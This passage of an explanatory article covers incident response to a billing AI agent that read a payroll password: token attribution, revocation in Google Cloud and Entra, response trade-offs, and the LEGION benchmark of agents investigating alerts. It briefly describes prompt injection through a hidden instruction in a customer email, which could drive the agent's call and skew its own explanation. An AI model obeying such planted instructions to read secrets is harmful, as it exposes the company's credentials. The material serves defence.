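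The team matched the password request to the log entry by time, method and resource. That works for an account that makes 100 calls a day. If many copies of the agent run at once, it's safer for the host to attach an identifier to each request and for both records to include it.

### The user behind the call

The timeline names the clerk only because the host wrote the clerk's request into the trace. With delegated authority, a token can carry this information itself. OAuth token exchange, a standard way to swap one token for another, defines a field called the "act" claim, short for "actor". A simplified token for the billing agent might contain:

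```
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-billing" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the user whose authority the agent is using, and the `sub` inside `act` (actor) is the agent making the call. If the billing agent hands the work to a second agent, the new token can have the second agent in `act` and the billing agent in another `act` nested inside it. Under the standard, those earlier actors are informational only, so a service shouldn't use them to decide access.

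With the claim, the team can ask clerk 17 about the request and check whether the clerk was entitled to payroll data. The service that receives the token has to log the claim, or investigators won't have it.

Many agent tokens don't identify a user. Microsoft says its tokens for application-only work carry no user context. If users can reach an agent without signing in through Entra, its audit records can't link a call to a particular person. Microsoft offers a check that searches each agent's last 30 days of sign-ins for evidence of real users. It's worth running before an incident, because a team can't recover user identities afterward if they weren't recorded.

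### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The agent's own explanation of why it read the password may be unreliable. As with the PocketOS "confession", the model would generate the explanation after the event, and it might give a different reason if asked again. If a hidden instruction caused the call, that instruction may still be in the model's input and could shape the explanation too.

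The agent's explanation can still suggest where to look. If the agent mentions an instruction in a customer's email, the team can open the email and check. The team should question the agent with its tools switched off, so that the question can't lead to another call.

### Whether existing tokens keep working

Replacing a stolen key doesn't necessarily end the thief's access. A program uses a key to obtain short-lived access tokens, then sends a token with each call. According to Google Cloud, service account tokens exist separately from the credential used to generate them and can't be revoked. They last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed longer lifetimes.

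According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for disabling a service account, Google rejects a disabled account's existing tokens and refuses requests for new ones. If someone re-enables the account before the existing tokens expire, Google accepts them again.

Suppose a thief uses a stolen key at 10:00 to get a token that lasts until 11:00:

| What the company does | When the thief's token works |
| --- | --- |
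| Deletes the key at 10:10 | Until 11:00 |
| Disables the account at 10:10 | Until 10:10 |
| Disables the account at 10:10 and re-enables it at 10:40 | Until 10:10, then from 10:40 to 11:00 |

Google Cloud advises waiting at least 60 minutes after disabling an account before re-enabling it, or longer if the company allows longer-lived tokens. The company also has to delete the stolen key before re-enabling the account, or the thief can get another token. If anyone suspicious has permission to generate tokens for the account, the company should remove that permission too.

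Microsoft's tokens raise the same problem. A service can accept a token because its signature is valid and it hasn't expired, without checking with Entra whether anything has changed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) puts the usual wait for expiry at 60 or 90 minutes. Microsoft addresses this with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra and the service exchange security events directly, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes. The service can then reject a token before it expires.

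This remedy has large gaps for software accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only calls to Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data, and only applications whose developers have opted in. It works when an administrator disables or deletes a service principal, or when Microsoft rates the service principal as high risk. It doesn't support managed identities, the accounts that Azure creates and manages for customers' programs. Microsoft lists service principals for a company's own applications as supported but doesn't mention agent identities, so a company should test whether its agents are covered.

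### Microsoft's four actions

An administrator reviewing a flagged agent in Entra can take one of four actions. In Microsoft's description, they work as follows:

| Action | Effect | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm compromise | Raises the agent's risk to High | The team has found misuse |
| Confirm safe | Clears the risk and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity | The alert was a mistake |
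| Dismiss risk | Closes this risk, but the system keeps flagging similar activity | The activity was unusual but harmless |
| Disable | Prevents all sign-ins by the agent | The agent has to stop |

If the billing agent had a legitimate reason to read the payroll password, "Dismiss risk" would be the better choice. The team would probably still want an alert the next time the agent did something similar.

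In Microsoft Entra, "Confirm compromise" blocks the agent only if the company has a policy that blocks high-risk agents. Microsoft warns that without one, Entra can record the agent as high risk but keep issuing tokens to it. Microsoft recommends first running the policy in report-only mode to see which agents it would affect. That mode won't stop an attack, so the company needs to test the policy and switch it on before an incident.

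A disabled agent also keeps its permissions. If someone later re-enables it, even by mistake, it can use them all again without a new approval. While the agent is disabled, the team should remove any permission that contributed to the incident.

Disabling one agent may not be enough, because Microsoft creates agents from templates called blueprints, and anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can take over all its agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that the company that published a blueprint manages its credentials, even for agents in customers' systems. If the billing agent came from an outside supplier's blueprint, the company using it could disable the agent or remove its permissions, but only the supplier could replace the stolen credential.

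### Choosing a response

The main options differ in how quickly they work and how much else they stop:

| Response | When it takes effect | What it stops | Main side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deny one permission (Google) | Usually within minutes, even for existing tokens | Only the denied calls | A thief keeps the account's other permissions |
| Delete a key (Google) | At once for new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire | Anyone relying on that key | The agent fails if it uses the same key |
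| Block high-risk agents (Microsoft) | At the next token request, or sooner with continuous access evaluation | Every agent rated high risk | A wrong rating stops a legitimate agent |
| Disable the account (Google) | At once, even for existing tokens | Every program that uses the account | All billing work stops |

If someone has stolen the credential, disabling the account is usually worth the disruption. If the agent can't stop work, the company can use a deny policy to block the account's access to sensitive APIs during the investigation. An administrator needs an organisation-wide role to create a deny policy, so the company should make sure someone on call has that role.

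Deleting a key does little to stop prompt injection, because the agent would follow the same instruction with its next credential. The team has to remove the malicious email and stop the agent, or at least deny it access to secrets. For an agent with its own Google identity, Google Cloud says to delete the running instance. Deleting the instance could destroy evidence, so the team should save the logs and trace first.

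The usual response to an agent error is to narrow a permission or provide a better tool, while a legitimate change usually requires updating the approved list. If the team hasn't yet determined the cause, denying the account access to secrets is a sensible first step, because the team can reverse it and most billing work can continue.

None of these responses makes the payroll password secret again, so the company has to change it unless it can establish that the password never reached anyone who shouldn't have it. To avoid an outage, Google Cloud recommends creating a new credential, giving it to every program that needs it, and only then revoking the old one. The old credential keeps working until that last step, so if someone is already using it to take payroll data, revoking it immediately may be better, even if that causes a short outage.

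Disabling the account on every alert would be a poor rule. In the earlier example of a company with 500 agent accounts, it would shut down about 50 legitimate agents every day.

Someone with the right authority must also make the decision. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who handles technical operations and incidents, from its sponsor, who is accountable for the business decision and can authorise a suspension. For the billing agent, these might be an engineer and the billing manager. The team should know how to reach both before it needs them.

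### How well language agents investigate alerts

Gathering this evidence takes time, so companies may want to give the job to another AI agent. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the security company Legion Security, tested how well language agents do this kind of work.

The researchers simulated two companies, including a healthcare company with about 300 employees and 600,000 logged events. The logs included sign-ins, emails, files and cloud API calls. The researchers then inserted attacks based on 74 scenarios written by a security expert. One scenario involves stealing passwords and keys from a cloud secret store, much like the activity that triggered the billing agent's alert. The simulation also included harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as late-night work and sign-ins by travelling employees.

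Each agent received a short alert and had to investigate it with simulated security tools, using up to 20 model calls. The main experiment used GPT-5.5 in five designs. In the simplest, the model could reason and call tools freely. Others made it plan first, had a second model criticise its draft, or divided the work among specialists.

The reports had to state what happened and list the attacker's indicators, such as network addresses and web domains. These are the average results for the five designs at the healthcare company:

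| Kind of attack | Scenarios | Expected conclusions reported | Attack events found | Attacker's indicators reported | Share of reported indicators that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action, within minutes | 4 | 100% | 97% | 76% | 56% |
| Several steps, within hours | 44 | 97% | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| A campaign over several days | 26 | 86% | 82% | 89% | 60% |

The agents usually identified what had happened but often flagged harmless addresses and domains as malicious. If a company automatically blocked ten indicators from a report on a multi-day campaign, about four of the blocks would be mistakes. Tripling the harmless but suspicious-looking activity barely changed the results for the one design tested that way.

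The choice of model mattered more. In a smaller test of four other models using the simplest design, the share of correct indicators ranged from 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 75% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Amouyal and colleagues report that the agents clearly beat a fixed sequence of expert-written checks.

The agents did worse when an attack was slow or used valid access. In a scenario where criminals redirected invoice payments over several weeks, the agents reported between 38% and 75% of the expected conclusions, depending on their design. When an employee downloaded large amounts of data before resigning, they reported 52% to 72%. The employee was allowed to take every action, so the signs of trouble were unusual volume, timing or choice of files, as they often are when a service account is misused.

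### What this means for automation

LEGION may overstate how well agents would do in a real company. One of the agents' tools looked up addresses and domains in a threat database built from the simulation's own attack data, and real databases would miss many new attackers. Results fell only slightly when the researchers removed most of the other tools that did some of the detection work, but the agents still had the threat lookup.

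Every scenario also contained an attack, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would correctly dismiss a harmless alert, and an agent that treated every alert as an attack would score no worse for it. A team using a first-seen rule would mostly need the agent to dismiss harmless alerts, since nearly all of the rule's alerts are false.

The simulated logs also don't include an AI agent's trace or deployment record, so the test provides little evidence about telling prompt injection from agent error. There is no comparison with humans yet, although the researchers say one is under way. They conclude that, at this level of precision, it would be difficult to let agents investigate on their own.

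For now, it seems reasonable to let an agent collect the log entries, match them to the trace and draft answers to the five questions, while a person decides whether to disable the account. Similarly, Computer Weekly reports that Google's alert investigation agent produces summaries and recommendations for human defenders.

A company could also automate a small, reversible step, such as denying an account access to secrets after an unexplained first read. This would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but far less than disabling the account would.

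The investigating agent also needs protection, because it would have to read the customer's email, including any hidden instruction, to explain the billing agent's alert. It should have a read-only account that can't open secrets or send anything outside the company, and it shouldn't be able to close the alert by itself.
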